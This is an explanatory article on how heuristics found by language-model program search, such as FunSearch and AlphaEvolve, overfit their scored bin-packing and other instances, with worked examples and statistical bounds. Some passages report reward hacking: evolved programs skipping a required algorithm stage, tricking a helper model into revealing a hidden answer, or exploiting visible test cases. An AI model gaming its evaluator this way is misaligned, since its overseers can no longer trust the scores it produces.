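# Overfitting of machine-discovered heuristics to benchmark instances and fixed problem sizes

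## What it means for a discovered heuristic to overfit

In 2023, FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with an automatic scorer, produced a rule for packing items into bins. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested the rule on lists of 5,000 items of the kind that had guided the search. The rule used 0.69% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the standard simple rule, Best-Fit, used 4.14% more. On a broad suite of 6,064 other packing problems, FunSearch's rule averaged 113% above the minimum, while Best-Fit stayed under 6%.

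The packing rule is a heuristic, a program that gives good but not provably best answers to a class of problems. A heuristic overfits when its score improves more on the problems that guided its discovery than on the inputs its discoverers claim it covers. The term comes from statistics and machine learning, where a flexible enough model can match its training data closely and still predict new data badly. Automated program search has the same weakness, and it can be harder to notice because the output is a few lines of readable code, which tend to look general even when they aren't.

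### The search loop

FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve are the best-known systems of this type. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe the first, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the second. In both, a person supplies a starting program, which can be trivial, and an evaluator: the program that runs a candidate on concrete problems and returns its score. Each concrete problem, such as one list of items to pack, is an instance. The system then cycles through these steps:

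1. It draws a few earlier programs from a database, favouring high scorers, and places them in a prompt. The language model writes a new variant.
2. The evaluator runs the variant on the chosen instances.
3. The evaluator throws out variants that crash, run too long or return invalid answers. It combines the results of the rest into an overall score, often just the mean.
4. The variant goes into the database with its score, where it can serve as raw material for later prompts.
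5. The cycle starts again.

FunSearch evolves a single function of up to about 20 lines and uses roughly a million proposals. AlphaEvolve edits whole files and needs only thousands. It can also test candidates on easy cases first and move only those that do well on to harder ones.

Heuristics can overfit because they are selected only by their scores from the evaluator. Davis (2024) points out in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* that the language model in FunSearch is not even given a statement of the problem. It is shown two earlier versions of a function and asked for a third. The evaluator gives the same credit to a change that helps on every list of items as to one that happens to help on the twenty lists used for testing.

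It therefore helps to name instances according to when they are used. Scored instances are those whose results guide the search. Validation instances help someone choose among finished candidates but don't influence the search. Held-out instances stay unused until someone has chosen the final candidate. For one of its packing rules, FunSearch used 20 randomly generated lists as scored instances. Its developers tested the finished rule on four public collections, OR1 to OR4, which were therefore held-out. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a study of language models that write code for graphics processors, kept one configuration behind an information barrier and scored it once, after the search had ended. Of the improvements on the scored configurations, 30% failed to carry over to the held-out one.

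### Online bin packing

Much of the evidence on overfitting concerns online bin packing, in which items of various sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next item is known. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. First-Fit puts each item into the earliest-opened bin with room. Best-Fit puts each item into the fullest bin with room. Both open a new bin only when the item fits in no open bin.

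Take bins of capacity 10 and six items of sizes 5, 7, 3, 5, 4 and 6, in that order.

| Item | First-Fit | Best-Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | bin 1 | bin 1 |
| 7 | bin 2 | bin 2 |
| 3 | bin 1 | bin 2 (now full) |
| 5 | bin 3 | bin 1 (now full) |
| 4 | bin 3 | bin 3 |
| 6 | bin 4 | bin 3 (now full) |
| Bins used | 4 | 3 |

The sizes add up to 30, so no method could use fewer than three bins. The usual measure, excess bins, is the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower bound of this kind. Here Best-Fit has 0% excess and First-Fit has 33%.

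If the list is 5, 7, 2, 3, 3, 10, the total is still 30, but this time First-Fit needs three bins and Best-Fit needs four. Best-Fit puts the 2 in the bin with the 7, which leaves a gap of 1 that no later item can fill. Either rule can therefore do better on a single instance, and someone who had seen only one of these lists could calculate correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

FunSearch's packing rules have the same structure as Best-Fit. A function takes the item and the room left in each bin and gives every bin a priority, and the item goes into the bin with the highest one. The search began from Best-Fit and changed only that function. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, several of the resulting rules use a nearly full bin only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise pick a bin that will keep a larger, more usable gap. Two of the rules come up often. The FunSearch uniform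 rule was evolved on item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100, and the FunSearch Weibull rule, which did so badly on the broad suite, was evolved on sizes from a Weibull distribution (a hump-shaped curve common in models of real scheduling loads).

### Heuristics and constructions

The same search loop also produces constructions, each of which is a mathematical object, or a program that outputs one, for a stated size or dimension. A construction cannot overfit in this sense unless someone makes a broader claim for it. FunSearch's best-known construction is a cap set, a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three lie on a line. In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set with 512 vectors, where the previous record was 496. Anyone can check by computer that the 512 vectors satisfy the condition, and the result then stands even if the program that built it performs poorly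 in dimension 9.

A low success rate across runs can therefore be a warning sign for a heuristic but not for a construction. Only four of 140 FunSearch runs found a construction of size 512, but this only means that the search needs more computing time, since one valid object is enough. If only four of 140 runs had produced a top-scoring packing rule, the obvious worry would be that those four had got lucky on the scored lists.

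*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses AlphaEvolve in two modes. In "search mode", each evolved program gets a time budget, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can at one fixed size. The program may well be useless for anything else, but this doesn't matter because the object is the result. In "generalizer mode", the program has to solve the problem for any size *n*, and the evaluator scores it across a range of sizes. A program from generalizer mode can overfit because it is also meant to work at sizes on which it was never scored.

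In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) let coding agents read the evaluator's source code, including its fixed test cases, and compared the results with runs in which the evaluator stayed private. On a circle-packing task that asks for one specified arrangement of 26 circles, access changed the score by less than 1%. On a signal-filtering task, where the program is supposed to work on a family of signals, access raised the score on the original test cases by an average of 0.093 (on scores of about 0.7), but almost all of that advantage disappeared on new kinds of signal.

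### Three gaps between the score and the claim

A heuristic's score can mislead for three separate reasons. Let *E(D, n)* be a rule's average excess bins over all lists of *n* items with sizes drawn from distribution *D*, and let *Ê* be its average on the scored instances, which came from *D* at size *n*. Suppose the claim is about some other distribution *D′* and size *n′*. Then the shortfall splits exactly:

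*E(D′, n′) − Ê = [E(D, n) − Ê] + [E(D′, n) − E(D, n)] + [E(D′, n′) − E(D′, n)]*

The first bracket is sampling error. The scored lists are a small sample, and the rule may suit them better than other lists of the same kind. The search makes this error larger because it picks the best of thousands or millions of candidates on those same lists. The second bracket is distribution shift, a difference between the kind of inputs scored and the kind met later. The third is size extrapolation, the use of a result at problem sizes or dimensions that nobody scored.

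Scoring more lists of the same kind shrinks only the first of the three brackets. Twenty thousand lists of 120 items with evenly spread sizes would give no more information about Weibull sizes, or about lists of 60 items, than twenty did.

Ai and colleagues' filtering task separates sampling error from distribution shift, because they scored the same programs on the original test cases, on new instances of the same signal families, and on new signal and noise distributions. When the evaluator was exposed, so that the agents could read the test cases, their own system scored 0.803, 0.745 and 0.721 respectively (higher is better). Most of the loss therefore occurred on new instances of the same families. When the evaluator was private, the scores were 0.733, 0.732 and 0.741, so the new distributions were not simply harder. These are averages of three runs, so the small differences are weak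 evidence, but the drop of almost 0.06 between the original test cases and new instances of the same families appeared only when the evaluator was exposed.

Distribution shift can hurt packing rules far more than that. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) kept the uniform and Weibull distributions but changed their parameters. Under one setting, the FunSearch Weibull rule performed too badly to appear on their chart.

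A heuristic can extrapolate well to larger instances and badly to smaller ones. The FunSearch uniform rule was scored on lists of 120 items. On longer held-out lists, its lead over Best-Fit grew from about 0.5 percentage points of excess bins on OR1 to about 2.5 on OR4. Herrmann and Pallez tried shorter lists and found that Best-Fit does better below about 90 items. They attribute this to the rule giving up some space early to close bins more efficiently later, which helps only if enough items are still to come.

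A heuristic can also fail at unscored sizes within the scored range. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve work on a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on an *n* × *n* grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The evaluator scored only values of *n* that are perfect squares (4, 9, 16 and so on). The search found programs that were optimal at every perfect square, but the one they then ran on all values of *n* was inconsistent at the sizes in between, even though the prompt had asked for a method that works for all *n*.

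### Specialists and broken evaluators

A specialist is a heuristic that performs well only on a narrow class of inputs, whether or not anyone intended that. Specialisation is often intended, so poor results on other inputs are not always a fault. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve refined the rules by which Spanner, Google's database, merges its stored files, and that this cut the ratio of data written to data requested by 20%. Such rules don't need to work on anyone else's database, but they would still be overfit if the 20% reduction held on the workloads used for scoring and shrank on later ones. Herrmann and Pallez likewise call the packing rules' failures on other distributions unsurprising, since the search had optimised each rule for a single distribution. They note that their own two-parameter rule has the same limitation once its parameters are fixed.

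Overfitting differs from a broken evaluator, although both can produce a high score and a disappointing program. An overfitted program solves the scored instances well, whereas a broken evaluator gives a high score to a program that doesn't solve them. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), a study of automated search in computer systems research, lists the two separately. Its example of overfitting is a scheduling policy that fails on patterns of machine availability it was not scored on. Its example of the other failure, which it calls reward hacking, is a program that gets a higher score by skipping a required stage of the algorithm.

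Georgiev and colleagues describe a case where guarding against overfitting did not prevent reward hacking. AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identify a hidden mathematical function, partly by asking simple questions of a cheap language model that had access to the answer. To prevent overfitting, the researchers scored each program on about a hundred hidden functions. The best programs were those that most quickly tricked the model into revealing the function. Scoring on a thousand functions would have rewarded the same trick, but restricting the model's replies to "yes" or "no" helped. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) also treats the two problems separately, recommending diverse test sets and separate validation sets to prevent overfitting, and tighter limits on which code the search may edit to prevent reward hacking.

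### Claimed scope

Whether a heuristic overfits therefore depends on what people claim for it. The claim that the FunSearch uniform rule beats Best-Fit at online bin packing is false. Limiting the claim to item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100 makes it more accurate, but it still fails on short lists. If the claim is also limited to lists of at least 120 items, it agrees with all the measurements above. The code is identical in each case. Herrmann and Pallez's main complaint about the original work is similar. They object that the search addressed particular, previously unstudied settings of the uniform and Weibull distributions, but the paper presented the result as progress on an established open problem.

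A claim that someone else can test fits into one sentence:

*On [kind of input] at [range of sizes], [program] beats [baseline] by [amount, on a named measure], as measured on [number] held-out instances.*

For the FunSearch uniform rule, the claim is that it beats Best-Fit by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points of excess bins on lists of 120 or more items, with sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100 and bins of capacity 150, as measured on 80 held-out lists. The claim for a construction is shorter because its size is a single number and it can be checked directly, without held-out instances.

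Researchers need to state what kind of input a heuristic is meant to handle before they test it. Otherwise, they could keep narrowing the description until it excluded every failure, and no heuristic would ever count as overfitted. *EPOCH* (2026), a search system, builds a version of this rule into its loop with an "evidence contract" that specifies what support a claim needs before the system may retain a candidate as a discovery.

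## How much a score on a few instances can prove

If a claim covers only the kind of input and the sizes that guided the search, distribution shift and size extrapolation don't apply, and sampling error is the only one of the three gaps left. Statistics can quantify that error, and the results are discouraging for searches that score candidates on 3, 5 or 20 instances.

### The best of many candidates

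Take a search that produces *K* equally good candidates and scores each one on *N* instances. A candidate's result varies from instance to instance with standard deviation σ, so its average over *N* instances misses its true average by a random error of about σ/√*N*. The search keeps the candidate with the highest average. Since all of them are equally good, the winner is simply the one with the luckiest error. Its score overstates its quality by that error, and the expected overstatement, or inflation, is at most

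*σ √(2 ln K / N)*

The proof is short if the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s* = σ/√*N*. Let *M* be the largest of the *K* errors. For any positive λ, the expected value of e^(λ*M*) is at most *K* e^(λ²*s*²/2), because the largest term can't exceed the sum of all *K*. Taking logarithms and using Jensen's inequality gives an expected *M* of at most (ln *K*)/λ + λ*s*²/2. This bound is smallest when λ = √(2 ln *K*)/*s*, where it equals *s*√(2 ln *K*).

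FunSearch makes about a million proposals, but academic searches are often far smaller. For example, *How to Guide LLM Generation* (2026), which compares several methods of evolving heuristics, caps each run at 200 programs and picks the one that scores best on the training instances.

| Candidates | Inflation with 5 instances | Inflation with 20 instances |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.46σ | 0.73σ |
| 1,000,000 | 2.35σ | 1.18σ |

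Trying 5,000 times as many candidates raises the inflation by only about 60%, while scoring on four times as many instances halves it.

Suppose a packing rule's excess bins have a standard deviation of one percentage point across lists. With a million equally good candidates and 20 lists, the winner could look 1.18 points better than it is, so a 0.5-point lead over Best-Fit on those lists would not be evidence that the winner is better. The FunSearch uniform rule's 0.5-point lead on OR1 is stronger evidence because the OR1 lists were held out of the search. Its expected inflation is therefore zero, and under the same assumption its standard error over 20 lists is about 0.22 points.

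The formula √(2 ln *K*) gives an upper limit, which is far too high when there are few candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the example of four candidates, where the formula gives 1.67 but the exact value is 1.03. For a million candidates, the two values are closer, at 5.26 and about 4.86.

Correlation between candidates also lowers the inflation. New variants copy most of their code from older ones, so an instance that is easy for one rule tends to be easy for its relatives. Luck that all candidates share doesn't affect which one wins, and it averages to zero over repeated draws of the instances. Identical copies of one program, for example, have no selection inflation, however many there are. The formula should therefore include only the noise specific to each candidate.

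Hu and Tang had language models from the Qwen family rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths word problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best one was kept if it beat the current instructions on a small set of items. To check how good the instructions really were, Hu and Tang tested them on another 600 items that were never used in the loop. Between 44% and 60% of the noise variance in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite, so choosing the best rewrite inflates its measured gain by 66% to 77% as much as it would if the rewrites' noise were independent.

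Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true quality has variance *s*² across candidates and the candidate-specific noise has variance *e*², the expected genuine share of the lead is *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²). In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 items, the genuine share ranged from 1% to 51%, depending on the model and task.

After 11 to 20 rounds, the final instructions scored 13.6 points too high on 16 items, 7.2 points too high on 64 and 1.7 points too high on 256 (relative to the gap the starting instructions already had). The formula predicts that the inflation should halve each time the number of items quadruples. The first drop is about that size, and the second is larger.

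Keeping a change only if it scores better biases the measured gains upward, even when there is just one candidate. Suppose a change makes a program worse by exactly one standard deviation of the noise. The loop accepts it only when noise makes it score better, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the measured gain overstates the true effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the harmful change is recorded as an improvement of about half a standard deviation.

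Code evolution has the same problem. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied searches for agentic scaffolds, which are programs that make a series of language-model calls to answer a question. Each search scored a few dozen scaffolds on competition maths questions from 2024, typically with only about 100 attempts per scaffold. On the 2025 questions, every search method's winner lost more than 10% in accuracy. Majority voting, which was not chosen by a search, lost only about 5%, so harder questions explain only part of the drop. When the researchers re-ran the winners ten times on the original questions, their accuracy was lower than the searches had reported, so the original scores must have been partly luck.

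Re-running works in that case because a language model's answers vary from run to run. A packing rule is deterministic, so re-running it on the same 20 lists gives the same score, even if those lists are unrepresentative. Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches on ten tasks that require heuristics for hard optimisation problems, and found so little variance in the evaluation that they saw no need for extra precautions. However, stable scores on one set of instances are no evidence of how a heuristic will perform on others.

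### Reusing the same instances

The calculation above assumes that all *K* candidates were written before any were scored. In a search loop, however, later candidates depend on earlier scores. Each score carries some information about the scored instances, so the search can combine several changes that each happened to suit those instances.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing holdout data can inflate a score, even on pure noise. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, so no method could predict the labels better than 50% of the time. Half of the points were for training and the other half were a "holdout" for checking. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined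 500 of the strongest into a classifier that scored over 63% on the holdout. The score was misleading, even with 10,000 points in the holdout, because the analyst had used those points both to choose the attributes and to test the classifier.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout:

1. It computes a candidate's average on the training data and on the holdout.
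2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it reports the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them use any of the budget. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 0.04 of the true accuracy. In a program search, the scored instances would serve as the training data and a second set as the holdout. The second set would not be strictly held out, because it would influence the search, but its scores would stay close to the true performance.

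Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler rule for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin η, and otherwise repeats the old score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a competitor can see only about 1/η improvements, no matter how many entries they submit. For *k* submissions and *n* data points, the leaderboard's error is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). No leaderboard can guarantee an error of lower order than (log *k*/*n*)^(1/2).

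An ordinary leaderboard is far easier to exploit. An attacker submits *k* sets of random guesses at the *n* hidden labels, keeps the sets that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. The combined guess has an apparent advantage over chance that grows like √(*k*/*n*), but it does no better than chance on labels outside the leaderboard.

Ordinary competitors overfit a leaderboard much less. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest whose leaderboard used 3,600 labels. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard. They suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether a new entry clearly beats the old one are already, in effect, following the Ladder.

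Neither method works for a search on 20 instances. With *k* = 1,000,000 and *n* = 20, the Ladder's error expression comes to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, before any constant factor. Parallel searches make the problem worse. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of data points the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor has. A team that runs ten searches on the same instances and pools the results is much like a competitor with ten accounts.

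### Counting the feedback

*Gaming Without an Attacker* applies this reasoning to search loops and gives an explicit margin of error:

*r = B √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )*

- *N* is the number of scored instances, drawn independently from one distribution.
- *B* is the range of possible scores on one instance, from worst to best.
- *k* is the total feedback that the search receives, in bits. A yes-or-no answer is one bit.
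- β is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.

With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate tested during the search has a true average more than *r* below its measured average.

The proof counts the programs that the search could have tested. Once the proposer's random choices are fixed, its first candidate is settled before anyone draws the instances, and each later candidate depends only on the feedback so far. The possible runs therefore form a tree that branches with each piece of feedback. With *k* bits of feedback, the tree contains at most 2^(*k*+1) programs, all settled before the draw. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given program's measured average exceeds its true average by more than *r* is at most e^(−2*Nr*²/*B*²). Setting this equal to β/2^(*k*+1) and solving for *r* gives the formula. The failure probabilities of all the programs in the tree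 then add up to at most β, and the tree includes every program the search tested.

Suppose a loop runs for ten rounds, receives one bit per round (whether the new candidate beat the current one) and scores candidates on three configurations. With β = 0.05, the sum under the root is (11 × 0.693 + 3.00)/6 = 1.77, so *r* is about 1.33*B*. This margin is wider than the entire range of scores, so it is too wide to be informative. Reducing *r* to 0.1*B* would take about 530 configurations. The study's actual loop returned detailed timings, which the paper counts as 1,920 bits over ten rounds. With that much feedback, the same precision would take about 67,000 configurations.

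The paper also proves that no better formula is possible in general, apart from constant factors. The proof assumes what the paper calls richness, which means that programs can sort instances into *m* equally likely groups, and that someone can write a program that beats a reference program by a fixed amount δ on any chosen groups and does worse by δ on others. The attack pairs up the groups. For each pair, it tests whether a program that favours the first group over the second beats the reference, which shows which group has more members among the scored instances. The final program favours the more common group in every pair. Its gains and losses cancel out over the whole distribution, so it is no better than the reference, but its measured score is higher by at least (δ/8)√(*m*/*N*) on average.

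With 48 instances, 12 groups and the largest possible δ, six yes-or-no answers guarantee an expected score inflation of 3 points on a 100-point scale. In simulation, the attack gained 14 points.

Richness is a mild assumption for programs that receive the problem's size or settings as an input, since they can branch on it. It is more doubtful for FunSearch's packing rules, whose only inputs are the current item and the room left in each bin. The paper also covers programs that can only single out individual instances. If a program singles out at most *L* instances, and no instance has a probability above μ, then the expected inflation is at most 2δ*L*√(μ/*N*), which is tiny when μ is tiny. This bound doesn't apply to programs that treat whole ranges of instances differently, such as all sizes below 1,000.

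### Choosing from a known family of algorithms

A different line of theory sets the feedback aside and looks at how varied the candidates can be. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, consider someone who draws *N* instances from an unknown distribution and picks whichever algorithm in a family does best on them. If costs lie between 0 and *H*, then

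*N ≥ c (H/ε)² (d + ln(1/δ))*

instances are enough, for some constant *c*. With probability at least 1 − δ (δ is now a failure probability), every algorithm in the family has a measured average within ε of its true average, and the chosen algorithm is within 2ε of the best in the family.

The pseudo-dimension *d* measures the family's flexibility. It is the largest number of instances for which we can set target costs, one per instance, so that every possible pattern of meeting and missing the targets is produced by some algorithm in the family. For a finite family, *d* is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of algorithms.

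Many infinite families are also simple in this sense. One greedy rule fills a knapsack by taking items in order of value/size^ρ, where ρ is a number to tune. As ρ varies, the order changes only when two items' scores cross, and each pair crosses at most once. On *s* instances with *n* items each, there are at most about (*sn*)² crossings, so the family behaves in at most about (*sn*)² + 1 different ways. Producing every pattern of hits and misses would take 2^*s* ways, so the family can do that only if *s* is not much larger than log *n*. Gupta and Roughgarden prove similar results for one-parameter greedy rules in scheduling and graph problems, and for local search. For a family of sorting algorithms that first distribute the numbers into buckets, the limit on *s* is much weaker, slightly more than *n*.

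Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2019), in *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, extend this to any family of algorithms with tunable parameters whose performance on a fixed instance is "piecewise structured". In such a family, a limited number of boundaries divide the parameter settings into regions, and performance follows a simple formula within each region. With *p* parameters, *q* straight boundaries per instance and performance that is constant or linear within each region, the pseudo-dimension is at most of order *p* ln(*pq*). The theory covers clustering, integer programming, DNA sequence alignment, RNA folding and some voting and auction rules.

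These guarantees hold for every member of the family at once, so they apply whether someone tuned the parameters by hand, by grid search or with a language model given every score. Dwork and colleagues likewise note that adaptive choice within a class does no harm once there is enough data to cover the whole class.

Evolved code belongs to a much larger family than a rule with two or three parameters. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) restates the classical result that, for a finite class of programs, the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. If *M* is the number of programs the search could have tested, the counting argument behind the formula for *r* implies that (ln *M* + ln(1/β))/0.02 instances are enough for a margin of 0.1*B*. The table uses this formula with β = 0.05 to compare different kinds of search.

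| What the search could have tested | Instances for a margin of 0.1*B* |
|---|---|
| One program, written in advance | 150 |
| Ten rounds with one bit of feedback each | 530 |
| A rule with two whole-number settings from 1 to 150 | 650 |
| A million programs, all written before any scoring | 840 |
| A million rounds, told only of promotions, at most 50 of them | 35,000 |
| Any program of up to 600 characters | 170,000 |
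| A million rounds with one bit of feedback each | 35 million |

The row with 50 promotions uses a counting argument from Dwork and colleagues. If at most 50 of a million answers are "yes", there are at most about a million to the power of 50 possible sequences of answers, far fewer than the 2 to the power of a million possible without that limit. Where two rows describe the same search, the smaller figure applies, so a million-round search for programs of up to 600 characters needs at most 170,000 instances.

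Even a margin of 0.1*B* may be too wide to be useful. If excess bins can lie anywhere between 0% and 10%, this margin is one percentage point, twice the FunSearch uniform rule's lead on OR1. But all these figures allow for scores that vary across the full range from one instance to the next. When scores vary much less, refined versions of the inequality give narrower margins.

### What the guarantees leave out

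These bounds describe the worst case. A large *r* means that the scores can't rule out overfitting, but it isn't evidence that overfitting occurred. In the kernel experiments from *Gaming Without an Attacker*, the bound was useless throughout, but 70% of the improvements carried over to the held-out configuration.

The bounds also assume that the scored instances are fresh, independent draws from the distribution the claim is about. The three configurations in those experiments were a fixed grid, so they didn't meet this condition. The bounds don't cover distribution shift or size extrapolation, however small *r* becomes.

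If the scored instances came from a broader distribution, such as lists of 20 to 10,000 items, the guarantee would cover that mixture, but only on average. If 1% of the lists are short and the rule does as badly as possible on all of them, the average changes by at most 0.01*B*, which is far too small to detect with a margin of 0.1*B*.

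## Testing a packing rule on other kinds of input

To measure distribution shift, someone has to run the finished rule on other kinds of list and compare it with the classical rules. A thorough test has six steps:

1. Reproduce the rule's published results, to check that the test program runs it correctly.
2. Gather collections of lists that differ in item sizes, bin capacity and length.
3. Run the classical rules on the same lists.
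4. Choose more than one measure of quality.
5. Look at how results vary between collections, as well as at the average.
6. Map the kinds of list on which each rule wins.

### How the developers tested their own rules

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested FunSearch's two packing rules on held-out lists, but each rule's held-out lists drew item sizes from the same distribution as its scored lists. For the uniform rule, they chose the winning rule on 20 validation lists of 250 items, about twice as long as the scored lists. For the Weibull rule, they used five scored lists and five validation lists, all with 5,000 items and bins of capacity 100. The sizes came from a Weibull distribution with shape 3 and scale 45, averaging about 40.

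| Held-out lists | First-Fit | Best-Fit | FunSearch rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1: 20 lists, 120 items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2: 20 lists, 250 items | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3: 20 lists, 500 items | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4: 20 lists, 1,000 items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull: 5 lists, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull: 5 lists, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
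| Weibull: 1 list, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The Weibull rule's percentage of excess bins shrinks on longer lists because the number of bins it wastes is almost constant. Five thousand items of average size 40 need at least about 2,010 bins, so an excess of 0.68% is about 14 bins. The excess is about 13 bins for 10,000 items and 12 for 100,000. Best-Fit's waste grows with the list, from about 80 bins for 5,000 items to about 1,500 for 100,000. Although a dozen wasted bins hardly matter on 100,000 items, they would be a large share of the roughly 40 bins that 100 items need.

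Romera-Paredes and colleagues wanted rules that work on lists of any length, so they excluded functions that explicitly used the number of bins. They ran the Weibull search ten times. Every run found a rule that beat First-Fit and Best-Fit, with an average excess of 0.44% on lists of 10,000 items, so the search reliably finds good rules for this distribution.

Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, describe a later system, EoH, that evolves a short description of each rule's idea together with its code. It made about 2,000 language-model queries, compared with FunSearch's million, and also scored rules on five Weibull lists of 5,000 items. They tested the winner, the EoH rule, on 15 combinations of list length and bin capacity, with five lists for each. These are the results at the smallest and largest capacities:

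| Items | Capacity | Best-Fit | FunSearch Weibull rule | EoH rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.87% | 3.78% | 2.24% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 4.08% | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.09% | 0.33% | 0.61% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4.50% | 6.75% | 2.13% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 3.91% | 1.47% | 0.78% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 3.95% | 0.74% | 0.61% |

On lists of 1,000 items, the FunSearch Weibull rule used more bins than Best-Fit at capacities of 300 and above. Best-Fit's results barely changed with capacity, which suggests that the item sizes grew along with the bins, since small items in large bins would pack more tightly. If so, the lists with capacity 500 are nearly the same problem in finer units, and the change of units alone roughly doubled the FunSearch rule's waste, from about 15 bins to nearly 30.

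Liu and colleagues tested the EoH rule on 75 lists, all with Weibull item sizes. They report "excellent generalization performance to out-of-distribution instances", but they tested only changes in list length and bin capacity.

They also ran a version of the search that evolves code without descriptions. Its best rule, the code-only rule, had 3.23% excess bins on lists of the scored kind, 24.55% on lists of 10,000 items and 148.63% on lists of 1,000. They concluded that it overfits, but the last figure is hard to reconcile with the code they printed. A thousand of these items need about 402 bins, so an excess of 148.63% means about 1,000 bins, one for every item. The printed rule gives empty bins the lowest possible score, so it should open a new bin only when an item fits nowhere else. Any two bins filled this way hold more than one bin's capacity between them, because otherwise the first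 item in the later bin would have gone into the earlier one. The total therefore can't be much more than twice the minimum, an excess of about 100%. Perhaps the code they ran differed from the code they printed, but either way this is weak evidence of overfitting.

Later systems have largely been tested on the same kinds of list. *X-evolve* (2025) reports results on OR1 to OR4 and on Weibull lists. *HiFo-Prompt* (2025) covers nine combinations of list length and bin capacity, with five Weibull lists for each, and describes its rules as "robust across varied problem characteristics".

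*GigaEvo* (2025) lowers the excess on Weibull lists from FunSearch's 0.68% to 0.55%. On lists of 5,000 items, that difference is less than three bins in 2,000. FunSearch's Weibull rule scored 0.68%, 0.69% and 0.80% in three papers that tested it on lists of this length, presumably because they drew different lists. Much of the improvement could be luck, unless both rules were tested on the same lists.

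### A broader set of lists and rules

Sim and colleagues drew their 6,064 lists from 12 collections, nearly all in a public library of packing problems. They left out the two OR-Library collections that match FunSearch's scored and validation lists. The largest collection has 3,840 randomly generated lists, with bin capacities from 50 to 1,000. Another has 29 lists of a million items each, with item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution and bins of capacity 100. The smallest has ten lists of 200 items each, with bins of capacity 100,000.

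Many of these lists came from research on offline packing, in which a program sees all the items before it starts. Their items can appear in the order of an optimal packing. That would be a strange order for items to arrive in online, so the researchers shuffled the lists.

They tested five evolved rules: the FunSearch uniform rule, a second FunSearch rule evolved on the same uniform lists, the FunSearch Weibull rule, the EoH rule and the code-only rule. The earlier papers had used only First-Fit and Best-Fit as classical baselines. Sim and colleagues added three more:

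- Next-Fit keeps a single bin open and closes it as soon as an item doesn't fit.
- Worst-Fit puts each item into the emptiest open bin.
- Almost Worst-Fit tries the second-emptiest bin first.

These weak baselines are rarely the best choice overall, but some do well on particular kinds of list, and they make it obvious when an evolved rule is doing very badly. All ten rules are deterministic, so each needed only one run per list. The figures for the FunSearch uniform rule on OR1 to OR4 match the published ones exactly, which is good evidence that the test program ran it correctly.

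### Measures of quality

The main measure was the average percentage of bins used beyond a lower bound, which is the total size of the items divided by the bin capacity. This bound is sometimes far below the number of bins needed. For example, if every item is slightly larger than half a bin, each one needs its own bin, and even a perfect packing has an excess of nearly 100%. The percentage is therefore most useful for comparing rules on the same lists.

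Another measure, Falkenauer fitness, gives a higher score to packings that fill some bins completely than to packings that spread the empty space evenly. It raises the filled fraction of each bin to a power and takes the average. With a power of 2, one full bin and one half-full bin score (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, while two bins that are three-quarters full score 0.5625. On these collections, its results were much the same as those for excess bins.

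The researchers also counted wins. A rule wins a list if no other rule uses fewer bins, so several rules can win the same list. A rule that wins often can still have a worse average than other rules. In one collection of 100 lists, the EoH rule won 81%, but it lost the others by enough that its average excess was 10.3%, compared with 9.6% for the best rules.

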